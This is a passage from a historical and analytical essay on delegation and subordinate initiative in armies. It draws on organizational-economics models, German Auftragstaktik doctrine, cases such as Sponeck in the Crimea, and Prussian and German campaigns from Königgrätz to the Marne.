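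Alonso and colleagues found that when managers are fairly even-handed, letting them decide separately works better than centralizing decisions, however important coordination is. This holds when λ, which measures the managers' partiality, is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61). Centralization is better only when the need for coordination and the managers' partiality are both large.

The reason is how the managers communicate. When coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to each division's own conditions and moves both decisions towards a compromise. Managers who foresee this exaggerate, so headquarters learns less. The two managers tell each other more, however, because each has more to lose from a mismatch and so takes more account of the other. They still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

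The advantage of separate decisions can be tiny, though. With δ = 1, the lowest possible loss is 0.400 times the total variance of local conditions. At λ = 0.6, the formulas give a loss of 0.420 for separate decisions and 0.421 for central ones, a difference too small to justify reorganizing. At λ = 1, the losses are 0.500 and 0.460, so central decisions are clearly better. On these figures, a superior who is unsure how even-handed his subordinates are risks more by leaving them to coordinate than by deciding for them.

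In the model, headquarters also has no knowledge of its own. In August 1870 Moltke knew the roads and the positions of the other corps, which two corps commanders could not have learned by exchanging messages with each other. The result applies better to matters two neighbours can settle between themselves, like the ford in B Company's area at Holm. There, a good deal depends on whether A Company's commander cares about B Company's task almost as much as his own.

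An army can also split decisions between a commander and subordinates. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that a superior who keeps control of one of two linked activities and delegates the other can gain enough from better communication to make up for the lost control. This holds when the activities complement each other, but never when they are substitutes.

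### The cost of reporting

In the work discussed so far, reports are poor because the people writing them have their own aims. Team theory, an older literature that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out at length in 1972, assumes that everyone wants the same thing and deals only with the resources needed to communicate and process information.

The road model can also include delay. Suppose every report is honest and exact, but by the time the reply arrives the right stopping point has moved at random, by an amount with variance v. Waiting for orders then loses v, while delegating to a biased subordinate still loses b². With b = 0.1, the biased company commander is the better choice once the typical movement (one standard deviation) exceeds one kilometre. A headquarters can respond by answering faster or by arranging the work so that fewer decisions need an answer. More radios speed up answers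 only up to a point, because every extra report takes up the same officers' attention. Orders that contain a purpose and a few limits reduce the number of decisions that need an answer.

### What happened to firms in the Great Recession

These models predict that local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, tested this prediction against the opposite view, that hard times call for tough decisions from the centre. They used two large datasets, one on firms in ten OECD countries and one on establishments in the United States, and measured how much power headquarters had delegated before the 2008–09 recession. They then compared performance in industries that the crisis hit hard with performance elsewhere, judging severity by the fall in an industry's exports and the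 durability of its products.

Firms that had delegated more before the crisis outperformed centralized ones in the hardest-hit sectors. Aghion and colleagues found supporting results with two other measures of turbulence, product turnover and share price volatility. They concluded that neither managers' fear of bankruptcy nor changing coordination costs could explain the pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017) attributed about 15% of the differences between countries in GDP growth after the crisis to these differences in organization. That figure is best treated as a rough estimate, and the abstract of the published article does not repeat it.

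Aghion and colleagues measured delegation before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. But firms did not delegate at random, and those that trust their local managers may also have better ones. The comparison with less affected industries removes part of this problem, since good managers should help in calm industries too, but not all of it, because good managers may matter most in a crisis. The finding is also an average, and the researchers accept that decentralization will be the wrong choice in many environments.

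At General Electric in the 1980s, uncertainty led to more central involvement. Aghion and Tirole cite Chandler's observation that the corporate office left its long-established businesses largely alone, controlling them through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment. Results in those newer fields were harder to measure. A superior can more safely leave people alone when he can judge their performance afterwards. In war he often cannot, because a company of soldiers may do everything right and still lose a village.

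### What the models leave out

In the road model s is random, but in war the enemy can influence it. If he knows that the company has a fixed order to stop at five kilometres, he can make that the worst place to stop, which raises the loss from an average of 0.083 to as much as 0.25. The loss under full delegation is still only 0.010, so the case for latitude is stronger against such an enemy. But he may also learn that the company commander always goes a kilometre too far, and prepare the ground there.

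Under squared loss, such an overshoot counts as a small error that averages out over many decisions. But if going one kilometre too far means encirclement and the loss of the company, then with b = 0.1 the company is lost every time under full delegation, in eight situations out of ten under the nine-kilometre ceiling, and in four out of ten under the fixed order. When a small excess of initiative does as much harm as a large one and nobody can undo it, the ranking in the table reverses.

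Fear makes the subordinate's bias, b, unstable. A company commander who presses on too far in an exercise may refuse to leave a ditch under shellfire, and a limit on how far he may go is then no help. Fear can also distort what he sees, so that he no longer knows the true situation, s.

Training also changes b, which armies can control more than anything else in the model. Aghion and Tirole take the agreement between superior and subordinate as given, but note that recruitment, training and career design could all affect it. At b = 0.2, the best ceiling reduces the loss from 0.040 to 0.029, while training that halves the bias would reduce it to 0.010 with no ceiling. If subordinates learn to judge as their superiors would partly by making decisions and hearing what was wrong with them, latitude that does worse than a fixed order in this year's exercises may still be worth giving because it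 improves later decisions. A calculation about a single decision leaves out that gain.

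## When may a subordinate depart from an order?

A limit such as the nine-kilometre line works only if the company commander respects it. But his superior drew it in advance, and may have been wrong about something that matters more than a subordinate's habit of going too far. The German infantry regulations of 1906 warned officers against arbitrary decisions and against letting a know-it-all manner take the place of obedience. They also required a subordinate to change an order or not carry it out if the officer who gave it was in no position to direct its execution properly, or if events had made it out of date. The subordinate then had to report this to his superior and bear full responsibility.

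*Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) traces this rule through the later manuals. The 1921 edition left out the warning against arbitrariness. The 1933 edition restored both the warning and the duty to report a departure. Sonnenberger connects the return of the reporting duty with the spread of radio. Today's German army makes departure depend on a "fundamental change in the situation", meaning that the conditions or assumptions behind the mission no longer hold.

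### Three forms of initiative

The Bundeswehr does not formally define initiative, so Sonnenberger, a German lieutenant colonel, sorted it into three forms. The most ordinary is freedom within the mission. At Holm, the company commander with the mission order may attack along the riverbank instead of the main street without special justification.

A subordinate may depart from the mission itself if the situation has changed fundamentally, he needs to act quickly, and he cannot obtain his superior's decision or wait for it. His superior's intent still binds him. He must report the departure as soon as possible, and he will answer for it. The broken bridge at Holm is plainly a fundamental change, but if the radio works and the battalion commander can reply within a few minutes, this rule does not allow the company commander to choose a new objective without asking.

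Sonnenberger's last form of departure rests on the subordinate's professional assessment and may take him outside the intent. He may see an opportunity his superior did not foresee, or he may judge that fighting on will cost losses far out of proportion to what it contributes, or leave his unit unable to fight. German doctrine does not spell out this second case, which Sonnenberger derives by extending the idea of a fundamental change. He says that urgency and lack of contact are still required, but his summary table lists the conditions as "not specified", so the rule is least clear where the subordinate departs furthest from his orders.

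Departing from an order was meant for exceptional cases. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* quotes a 1944 document in which the head of training for a German reserve army put departure from the order at 5% and adherence at 95%.

### Would he have given this order?

To test for a fundamental change, Sonnenberger asks whether the commander would still have given this mission if he had foreseen what has happened since. Erwin Rommel's attack on Mount Matajur in October 1917 shows what a subordinate needs to answer that question.

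Rommel, then a lieutenant in the Württemberg Mountain Battalion, was preparing to attack Italian positions on the mountain when an order came from the rear for the battalion to withdraw. Most of his detachment marched back, leaving him a hundred riflemen and six heavy machine-gun crews. He considered withdrawing too, but decided that the battalion had issued the order without knowing the situation on the south slopes, so he attacked and took the summit.

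Rommel passes the test if the battalion commander wanted the Matajur and was pulling back only because he didn't know that an attack could succeed, since he would not have given the order had he known. But if the commander needed the battalion elsewhere, or knew of a threat to its flank, knowing more about the south slopes would not have changed his order. Rommel knew the slopes well but had to guess whether the commander had such reasons.

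It is also doubtful that Rommel met the condition about contact, since a message had just reached him from the rear and he could presumably have sent one back. His case depends on whether the opportunity would have lasted until the answer came. Sonnenberger classes the attack as a departure based on professional assessment, which seems right because the evidence that Rommel was serving his commander's intent comes from his own book.

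Since the attack succeeded, nobody had to settle these questions. Sonnenberger concludes that before the 1950s the only lasting rule for a commander who acted independently was that success justified everything. He asks how we would judge Guderian's and Rommel's drives through France in 1940 if a counterattack had cut their supply lines. He also points out that nobody knows how many subordinates misread the situation for every one whose initiative became famous. An officer needs criteria he can apply before he knows the result, and he can at least ask then what his commander would have ordered.

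But the question doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the purpose of his orders, like the company commander at Holm with the detailed order.

### The Prussian stories

Prussian officers liked to say that knowing when to disobey was part of their profession. Stahel quotes an essay by Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded a corps after the reforms of 1858. The prince recalled a general rebuking a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. The general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. The prince named neither man and did not say what the order was. The remark is good evidence of how Prussian officers saw themselves, but it does not show that anyone disobeyed.

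A similar story concerns Friedrich Wilhelm von Seydlitz, who led Frederick the Great's cavalry at Zorndorf in 1758. In it, Frederick repeatedly orders him to charge and finally threatens his life. Seydlitz replies that the king can have his head after the battle, but that he needs it until then. Seydlitz did lead charges at Zorndorf, but the exchange is an anecdote, and a suspiciously neat one. Even if it is true, he disputed only the timing of the attack and wanted the same victory as the king.

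Johann Friedrich Adolf von der Marwitz, another of Frederick's officers, refused to plunder the Saxon palace of Hubertusburg during the same war. His gravestone says that he chose disgrace where obedience brought no honour. His family wrote those words, and what he said to the king is much less certain than the refusal.

Ludwig Yorck's act at Tauroggen is much better documented. Yorck commanded the corps that Prussia had to supply for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. On 30 December 1812, without the king's authority, he signed an agreement with the Russians that made his troops neutral. King Frederick William III at first disowned it, but by March 1813 Prussia was at war with France. Earlier in 1812, Prussia had issued new drill regulations, largely Yorck's work, which recommended that skirmishers act on their own judgement. But a skirmisher's freedom to choose his own cover has little in common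 with a general's decision about foreign policy.

A case from the battle of Königgrätz in 1866 comes closer to the modern rule. General Constantin von Alvensleben of the Prussian Guards led his troops to relieve a hard-pressed neighbouring division. The General Staff later held him up as a model for marching to the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, and the king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. According to a 1903 biography that Sonnenberger cites, Alvensleben moved mainly because the neighbouring division's commander had asked for help. His own division commander had just told him to take up defensive positions and go no further, so he was less obedient than the official version suggested.

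Alvensleben departed from an order because he wanted to help his superiors win the battle, while Marwitz rejected what his superior, Frederick, wanted. A gap in the commander's knowledge can justify Alvensleben's departure but not Marwitz's refusal, because Frederick knew exactly what he was ordering and would have ordered it again.

### Sponeck in the Crimea

Most real cases are less clear. Lieutenant Colonel Werner von Raesfeld, who led a battlegroup against the Soviet winter offensive of 1941–42, gave both kinds of reason for one retreat. He argued that a Russian breakthrough had made his mission obsolete, and that he had a human duty to prevent further loss of life. He knew that Hitler had forbidden any withdrawal.

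Hitler had issued that order on 16 December 1941, with the threat of immediate court martial. Thirteen days later Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck ordered a retreat in the Crimea. He commanded the German corps on the Kerch peninsula, in the east, while Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army besieged Sevastopol in the west. Soviet troops landed near Kerch on 26 December. Sponeck had a single German infantry division, and he asked Manstein that day and again on the 28th to let him fall back to the narrow isthmus at Parpatsch. Manstein refused both times. On the 29th, Sonnenberger writes, four more Soviet divisions landed at Feodosia, in Sponeck's rear, where a German engineer battalion had no chance of stopping them. Sponeck ordered the withdrawal at once and informed Manstein. Manstein ordered him to halt, but the order did not reach Sponeck's command post.

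Manstein dismissed Sponeck, and a court under Hermann Göring sentenced him to death. The charge was negligent disobedience in the field, according to *Hans Graf von Sponeck*, a text from Germersheim, the town where he was imprisoned. Hitler commuted the sentence to six years (seven in some accounts). Sponeck had no part in the 20 July 1944 attempt on Hitler's life, but Heinrich Himmler had him shot three days later.

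Sponeck's lawyer argued that, under the German rule, an officer who had examined the situation thoroughly could replace an outdated order with his own decision if it fitted his superior's known intent. So the court had to establish what the situation was when Manstein refused the retreat, how it had changed by the time Sponeck acted, and whether Sponeck could assume that retreat suited Manstein's general plan.

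The landing at Feodosia was clearly a great change, but it is less clear that retreat suited Manstein's plan. He had refused it twice, and he tried to stop it when Sponeck reported it. If the test is whether Manstein would have given the same order had he known of the landing, he apparently would have. Sponeck has a better defence if the test concerns Manstein's purpose, which was to protect the rear of the army at Sevastopol, because a corps cut off at Kerch could not do that. His case fits Sonnenberger's description of a departure on professional assessment better than it fits the rule about a fundamental change.

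Sonnenberger thinks the retreat was professionally correct. Much of his detail comes from Eberhard Einbeck, who had been Sponeck's operations officer and was hardly a neutral source, but neither was Manstein in his memoirs. Manstein claimed that Sponeck had broken radio contact to avoid another refusal, while Einbeck blamed a damaged telephone exchange, the weather and a shortage of radios. The dispute matters because the rule excuses a subordinate who cannot reach his superior, but not one who deliberately cuts contact.

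The verdict doesn't settle any of this, because Sponeck's command had not yet received Hitler's order, Göring told one of the judges the sentence and the pardon before the hearing, and the regime wanted an example. Other generals refused openly. In November 1941, Gerd von Rundstedt reported that he could not carry out an order to hold near Rostov, and asked Hitler to change it or dismiss him. Hitler dismissed him, but then had to accept the retreat anyway. By refusing openly, Rundstedt left the decision with his superior and lost his post, but he could do this only because he was in contact and had time.

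### Criminal orders

In 1966 the Bundeswehr named a barracks in Germersheim after Sponeck because he had put his soldiers' lives above his own safety. The historian Erik Grimmer-Solem later studied Sponeck's earlier orders. In *»Selbständiges verantwortliches Handeln«* ("independent, responsible action", 2013), he concluded that Sponeck and his units in Ukraine had actively taken part in the struggle against "Jewish Bolshevism" and so helped make the regime's "ethnic cleansing" possible. Wesleyan University's *Grimmer-Solem’s Research Continues to Have Impact on the Ground in Germany* (2015) reports that the records showed close cooperation with the SS in numerous war crimes. The German air force agreed to rename the base. The Germersheim text now states that Sponeck saved many soldiers by refusing some orders and shared the guilt for the deaths of civilians and soldiers by obeying others.

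Sponeck used his independence to save his own troops but not to protect the Jews of Ukraine. The German rule on departures would not have prompted him to protect them, because it has a subordinate consider only whether an order still serves the commander's purpose, and an order to murder civilians may serve that purpose perfectly. Sonnenberger therefore calls Auftragstaktik value-neutral.

After the war West Germany limited soldiers' duty to obey. The Bundeswehr's principle of *Innere Führung* (roughly "inner leadership") subjects command to the constitution and to human dignity. Under section 11 of the Soldiers' Act, a German soldier must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime, and may refuse one that violates human dignity.

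Sonnenberger leaves these refusals out of his three forms of initiative because the soldier is following the law. A soldier who refuses a criminal order also doesn't have to show that the situation has changed or that he could not reach his superior. He can refuse even when his superior is beside him and repeats the order.

### What English-speaking armies allow

Australian soldiers have much less room to depart from an order than German ones, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. Australian mission command requires soldiers to follow lawful orders and gives them no leeway to vary or ignore them. A German subordinate may question an order, ask for more resources or different timings, and set guidance aside if it doesn't fit the situation. The Forge defends the German latitude as fair, because a subordinate who cannot question, reject or adjust an order cannot reasonably bear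 responsibility for his part. But it omits the German requirements of urgency and lost contact, which makes the German rule sound looser than it is.

American doctrine lies somewhere in between. The U.S. Army's 2012 manual let commanders deviate from orders that were unlawful, put soldiers' lives at risk or no longer fitted the situation. Sonnenberger found no American equivalent of letting commanders depart from an order on their professional assessment, though he thought the wording abstract enough to permit it.

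General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, seemed to go further in May 2017, when he called for "disciplined disobedience to achieve a higher purpose". *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example. An officer has orders to seize Hill 101 in order to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to take Hill 102 without having to call back for permission.

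On that last point Milley was more permissive than the German rule, under which an officer who can get an answer in time should ask. The example is also easier than most real cases. Hill 101 was part of a larger plan, and a neighbouring unit may be about to cross open ground believing that friendly troops hold the hill. And "destroy the enemy" is so broad that it would justify almost anything. Stahel notes that by the Second World War senior German officers quite often followed their own preferences on the pretext that their orders were "to destroy the enemy".

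War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* traces the idea in Milley's remarks to the "selective disobedience" that one of his predecessors endorsed in the late 1970s. The article regards disobeying a task to achieve its purpose as the least problematic kind of military disobedience. American writers disagree much more about lawful orders that an officer thinks are terrible, which Lawfare calls "lawful but awful". Milley's formula doesn't help with these orders, because the officer objects to their purpose.

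Milley was also cautious about what would happen to an officer whose disobedience went wrong. A War College scholar told Breaking Defense that the Army was still working out whether it would stand behind an officer who lost contact, used his initiative and caused heavy casualties or a friendly-fire incident. When pressed on the question at a public event, Milley said he did not want an army that tolerated no mistakes, but that an officer who failed to win a battle should be held accountable.

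## When did Prussian and German initiative do harm, from 1866 to the Marne?

Prussian generals who acted on their own in 1866 and 1870 rarely had to answer for it when it failed, because their side usually won the battle anyway. Some of them still spoiled the plan they were meant to carry out, and in 1914 the same habit helped wreck the German campaign that ended at the Marne.

### Königgrätz, 3 July 1866

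In the war against Austria, Moltke sent his armies into Bohemia by widely separated routes, intending them to converge on the main Austrian force. On the evening of 2 July, patrols from the First Army, under the king's nephew Prince Friedrich Karl, found a large body of Austrians near the fortress of Königgrätz. The Second Army, under the crown prince, was still some twenty miles away. Friedrich Karl thought he had found a major part of the Austrian army and, without asking Moltke, ordered his divisions to prepare to attack in the morning.

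He did report it at once. According to Sonnenberger, a messenger left for the Second Army at half past nine to ask for whatever units it could spare, and an aide set off for the royal headquarters soon afterwards. Moltke, woken around midnight, concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that the First Army would fail if it attacked alone. He told Friedrich Karl to pin the Austrians from the front and ordered the entire Second Army to march against their right flank. The crown prince's staff had promised only one corps, but they changed their minds when Moltke's order arrived at four in the morning. Their leading troops reached the field at about eleven.

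The Second Army's first troops arrived only just in time. General Eduard von Fransecky, one of Friedrich Karl's division commanders, had pushed further into a wood called the Swiepwald than anyone had planned, because he understood that he had to hold the Austrians there until the Second Army came. By noon his men were close to defeat, and Alvensleben's Guards relieved them. General Albert von Bonin, who commanded a corps of the Second Army, had permission to set off before his superior's orders reached him, but he waited for them anyway, and his advance guard did not move until half past nine. His caution could have done the Prussians as much harm as Friedrich Karl's haste.

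EBSCO's *Battle of Könnigrätz* gives the losses as about 43,000 Austrians (many of them prisoners), 1,500 of their Saxon allies and 9,000 Prussians. Historians disagree about whether the prince did any harm. Ohls (1994), in *The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke*, follows the American historian Trevor Dupuy, who doubted that Moltke would have wanted the prince to do anything differently, except to word his message to the Second Army more strongly. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that the prince exposed his own flank and made it much harder to encircle the Austrians completely. In Rosseels's account, Moltke let the attack go ahead only because cancelling it overnight would have caused confusion.

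The Austrians did escape in good order, but the Prussian army on the opposite flank had also failed to close its side of the ring, so Friedrich Karl deserves at most part of the blame. The stronger criticism is that he committed himself to a battle he could win only with a neighbour's help, before the neighbour had agreed to come. He got away with it because Moltke heard about it in time to send a whole army instead of one corps.

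### Spicheren, 6 August 1870

Moltke was less lucky with General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army against France. Moltke wanted the larger Second Army to hold the French in front, near the river Saar, while Steinmetz struck their flank and rear. On 3 August Moltke ordered him to concentrate around Tholey, north of the river, and explained that the two armies were to fight together. Steinmetz instead marched straight at the French, taking over roads that Moltke had set aside for the Second Army and cutting its main body off from its forward units.

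On 6 August Georg von Kameke, one of Steinmetz's division commanders, reached the Saar and found the bridges intact. The French had pulled back from the heights above the river the previous evening, and he took the troops he could see on the next ridge, at Spicheren, for a rearguard. His corps commander left the decision to him, so he attacked. But a whole French corps held the ridge. Other German units marched towards the gunfire and saved him, and the French withdrew that night. The Germans lost nearly 5,000 men. The French lost about 4,000, roughly half of them missing or captured.

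Kameke acted within the latitude his superior had given him, but he misjudged what was in front of him. Steinmetz has less of an excuse, because Moltke had told him the plan more than once.

Ohls, again following Dupuy, thinks the French, who were advancing slowly, would probably have moved into Moltke's encirclement if Steinmetz had not alarmed them by pressing forward. This is uncertain, because the French had already begun to fall back before Kameke attacked. It is much clearer that Steinmetz threw the German marches into disorder, which would have mattered whatever the French did next.

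Moltke responded by giving his commanders less latitude. He replaced general directives with direct orders and allowed only the royal headquarters to assign roads. During this period he bypassed two army commanders and sent orders directly to their subordinates. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by concealing where his headquarters was. Once the fighting around Metz was over and the pursuit began, Moltke went back to general directives for all the armies.

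### Gravelotte and St Privat, 18 August 1870

The largest battle of the war came before that pursuit, against a French army under Marshal Bazaine in strong positions west of Metz. Moltke wanted Steinmetz to engage the southern end of the French line at Gravelotte while Friedrich Karl, now commanding the Second Army, went round the northern end. Steinmetz was to keep his infantry back until the Second Army was in action. Instead he made repeated frontal attacks, which the French repulsed, inflicting enormous losses. This left him open to a counterattack, but Bazaine never made one.

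In the north, Moltke and Friedrich Karl had misjudged how far the French line extended. The line ended at the village of St Privat, where Prince August of Württemberg sent the Prussian Guard up an open slope before the Saxon corps beside it had got round the village. The Guard lost about 8,000 men, most of them in well under an hour. The Saxons then reached Roncourt, further north, and turned the French flank. Bazaine retreated into Metz. In the whole battle, the Germans lost about 20,000 men and the French about 12,000.

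Good and bad initiative are easier to compare here than anywhere else in the war, since both occurred on the same day under the same plan. Friedrich Karl received no orders from Moltke after the morning. He carried the turning movement further north than Moltke had foreseen, and on his own authority sent troops to cut the French communications in the Moselle valley. The military writer Fritz Hönig, whom Ohls quotes at length, gave him most of the credit for the victory because he had adapted Moltke's idea to very different conditions. Steinmetz and the Guard's commander were working from the same idea, but they attacked before the turning movement had taken effect. If they had waited, it would have kept their losses to an acceptable level.

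Moltke shared some of the blame. The king approved a last attack at Gravelotte that evening, which also failed, and Moltke later admitted that he should not have allowed it. Steinmetz lost his command within a month.

### Woide's verdict on 1870

The Russian general Karl Woide made the best contemporary case for initiative. His study of the independence of subordinate leaders appeared in German in 1895, after a two-volume work on the causes of victory and defeat in 1870. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*, he was the first neutral observer to attribute the German victory to the independence that the army officially granted its subordinate commanders and required of them. Woide thought initiative added to the drive of the high command and was so unfamiliar to the French that it affected them like a newly perfected weapon.

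Some of the fighting supports his view. On 16 August 1870 Constantin von Alvensleben, now a corps commander, attacked what he took for a rearguard at Mars-la-Tour, but it was most of Bazaine's army. He had misread the enemy at least as badly as Kameke had, yet his mistake was one of the most valuable of the war, because he kept attacking all day and so blocked the main road by which Bazaine could have escaped to the west.

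But Woide also called initiative a double-edged sword and wanted the army to make it a professional duty within defined limits. He warned against confusing it with a rage to attack anywhere, or with marching to the sound of the guns regardless of circumstances. His German readers seem to have taken up his praise of initiative more than his warnings. The Strategy Bridge reports that critics blamed him in part for the excesses that followed, when the German army made independence a principle of officers' education.

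The army's case studies also taught officers that independent decisions were good in themselves. The General Staff published these studies for officers who had never been to war, and Sonnenberger found no criticism of Steinmetz in them beyond a remark about his hidden headquarters. The staff even praised Friedrich Karl for attacking the Danish fortifications at Missunde in 1864, although the attack failed and caused nearly 200 casualties. Moltke had judged the river crossing there very difficult beforehand and later called it impossible.

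Sonnenberger suggests that the harm was hard to see partly because the wars of 1866 and 1870 had no continuous fronts, so a general who exposed his flank could usually count on a neighbour to march towards the fighting. Moltke was also dominant enough to bring the worst offenders back into line, and the French so often failed to exploit German mistakes. Woide's evidence therefore shows what initiative achieved against a passive opponent, but is a weaker guide to how it would fare against an active one.

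### Lorraine and East Prussia, August 1914

In August 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the elder Moltke's nephew and namesake, was chief of the General Staff and in practice commanded the German armies. He had adapted a plan by his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. Three armies on the right wing were to wheel through Belgium into northern France, outflank the French and drive them against the German forces in Lorraine.

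The German plan in 1914 gave Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded in Lorraine, a mainly defensive task. He was to tie down as many French troops as he could, giving ground if necessary to draw them away from the decisive wing. By 18 August he wanted to attack. Moltke's staff disliked the idea but would not forbid it, and told him the responsibility was his. On 20 August he attacked and drove two French armies back across the border. The French took up positions along their fortresses and the hills around Nancy, where his troops fought for more than two weeks at heavy cost without breaking through.

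Rupprecht won his battle, but his victory pushed the French out of the trap and into defences they could hold with fewer men. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops from Lorraine to Paris to form a new Sixth Army, which attacked the German right wing in September. Nobody can know whether the French would have advanced further into the trap if Rupprecht had waited. He had not disobeyed, because his superiors, who knew how his attack fitted the wider plan, had declined either to order it or to stop it. This came close to what Samuels calls Umpiring.

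In East Prussia, General Hermann von François openly ignored his orders. The German Eighth Army planned to let two Russian armies advance deep into the province and to defeat them one at a time. François, who commanded its I Corps, was supposed to fight further back to defend Königsberg, but he attacked the Russian First Army at the border. He did not tell his army commander, who learned of the battle when the corps artillery asked for more ammunition. François won, and nobody punished him. Sonnenberger leaves open whether François had thought about what his attack would do to the plan or just did not want to give up German soil.

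Ten days later François disobeyed again, near Tannenberg. Paul von Hindenburg and his chief of staff, Erich Ludendorff, had taken over the Eighth Army and were trying to surround the Russian Second Army. François delayed his attack on its left flank, partly because his artillery had not all arrived, and Ludendorff had to press him twice. After François broke through, Ludendorff told him to turn north to help a neighbouring corps. François kept going east, and his troops cut the Russians' line of retreat. The Germans took about 90,000 prisoners.

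### The Marne

The right wing consisted of Alexander von Kluck's First Army on the outside, Karl von Bülow's Second Army beside it and Max von Hausen's Third Army nearest the centre. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, follows their advance from Liège to the river Marne, east of Paris, through seven points where a commander made, or should have made, a major decision.

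| Date | The choice | What the commanders did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Keep attacking the fortress of Liège, or go round it through the neutral Netherlands | Bülow, with Moltke's consent, stopped the assaults and waited for heavy guns | Neither Bülow nor Moltke had a clear picture of the fighting |
| 22 August | Keep Kluck close to Bülow, or let him swing wider to the west | Bülow, whom Moltke had put in charge of both armies, kept Kluck close | Both thought the British were near Lille, but they were directly ahead of Kluck |
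| 23 August | Send Hausen to help Bülow, or further south to cut off the French | Hausen split his army in three, and the French escaped | A message to Moltke and back took ten and a half hours |
| 27 August | Keep wheeling, or chase a beaten enemy | Moltke ordered every army to attack and made Kluck independent again | Army commanders had exaggerated their successes |
| 30 August | Continue south-west, or turn south | Kluck turned south, which took him east of Paris | Kluck knew that the enemy in front of him had fled |
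| 3 September | Drop back to guard the flank, or keep pursuing | Kluck pursued across the Marne | Moltke had received no reports from Kluck or Bülow on 1 and 2 September |
| 9 September | Fight on, or retreat | Bülow retreated, and Moltke's envoy ordered Kluck's army to follow | Moltke had heard nothing from either army for two days |

Kluck's turn to the south on 30 August is the most notorious of these decisions. His critics say he abandoned Schlieffen's plan, which they understand as a march round the west of Paris. Sonnenberger rejects the charge, because Schlieffen had tried out advances on both sides of the city in his last war game, in 1905. Kluck's troops were tiring and far ahead of their supplies, Bülow had asked for help, and an enemy fleeing westwards was not worth chasing. Kluck also claimed in his own memoir that he reported the turn that evening and that Moltke approved it.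 Sonnenberger believes him, because Moltke approved a matching move by Hausen shortly afterwards.

Kluck's decision of 3 September is harder to defend. Moltke had ordered the right wing to push the French south-east, away from Paris, with Kluck following Bülow to protect the flank. But Kluck was a day's march ahead of Bülow, and his leading troops were already over the Marne. To obey, he would have had to stop and let the French get away. He crossed with three corps, left the rest of his army behind as a mobile flank guard, and informed Moltke and the neighbouring armies.

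Sonnenberger considers this proper initiative in a situation that had fundamentally changed. He was harsher in an earlier study, noting that Kluck blocked Bülow's line of advance and exposed the whole German wing to attack from Paris. The harsher view seems closer to the truth. Moltke wanted to drive off the French and guard against Paris, and Kluck pursued the first aim by risking the second. Kluck may have been right that Moltke misunderstood where the armies were, but he was wrong about Paris, and Moltke's order should have warned him.

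Moltke saw the threat by 4 September and ordered Kluck and Bülow to halt and face Paris. The order reached Kluck on the morning of the 5th and surprised him completely. He learned the general situation only that evening, when Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch of Moltke's staff arrived. By then Joffre's new Sixth Army had hit the flank guard.

Kluck turned west to fight the French Sixth Army, and tried to destroy it rather than hold it off. Bülow, under attack from the south, pulled back his right wing. Each man responded sensibly to the enemy in front of him, but together they opened a gap between their armies. On 7 September Kluck's staff learned that the British were moving into the gap, but did not know that Bülow had just made it wider. By the 8th it was about fifty kilometres across, covered only by cavalry and other weak forces. On Bülow's other side, Hausen had given his army a rest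 day on 5 September and kept to it even after hearing that Bülow was moving on, which left another gap of thirty kilometres.

Moltke sent Hentsch out again on 8 September with authority to give orders in his name. That evening Hentsch and Bülow agreed that the Second Army could hold if Kluck withdrew eastwards to join it. Bülow said that the fighting had burned his forces "to cinder". The next morning, after fresh reports of enemy troops in the gap, Bülow began to retreat without consulting Kluck. When Hentsch reached the First Army, its chief of staff told him that the British were moving slowly and that Kluck's right wing was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch repeated Bülow's phrase about the cinders, but not the conclusion that Bülow could hold with Kluck's help, and ordered the First Army to retreat. Neither Hentsch nor the chief of staff sent for Kluck, who was a few metres away.

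Estimates of the losses at the Marne vary with the days and armies that historians count, but historians agree that Germany had lost its chance to defeat France before turning on Russia. It is less clear whether the retreat was necessary. Kluck's staff expected to win that day, but there was a gap between his army and Bülow's, and a victory on the far right might not have saved Bülow.

### An old doctrine and a new plan

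Sonnenberger's explanation begins with the difference between the plans. In 1866 and 1870, the Prussian armies moved towards wherever they expected to find the enemy. The first to make contact held the enemy in place while its neighbours attacked his flanks. A general who arrived early or by the wrong road caused trouble, but the plan could still work. The plan of 1914 was a single turning movement by three armies, with timetables, assigned ground and an exposed outer flank. Each army had to keep pace with the next, and any of them could open a gap by winning its own battle too fast or in the wrong direction. The plan therefore needed much more synchronization, but Sonnenberger found no sign that anyone in the German army had discussed what this meant for command.

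In 1914 the manual for senior commanders was still the one that the elder Moltke had issued in 1869, reprinted in 1910 with minor changes. It left army commanders to coordinate with one another, and it did not require units in battle to make sure their reports got through. Higher headquarters were supposed to send officers to collect the information. The army also had no headquarters between the younger Moltke and the individual armies, so he had to put Kluck under Bülow on 17 August and then release him ten days later.

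Moltke was too far away to make up for this. He set up his headquarters at Koblenz, some 250 kilometres behind the right wing, partly to keep the emperor out of operational decisions, and later moved to Luxembourg. Staffs had to encrypt each radio message, pass it through relay stations and decrypt it, which by the end took up to twenty-four hours in each direction. An order sent in response to a report could reach an army two days after the events it dealt with.

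The generals also disagreed about the aim. Kluck wanted to outflank the entire enemy line, while Bülow and Hausen wanted to surround the French army directly in front of them. Moltke's orders were closer to Bülow's idea on 27 August and to Kluck's on 2 September. Under such orders, two commanders could each follow the intent as they understood it and still move in different directions.

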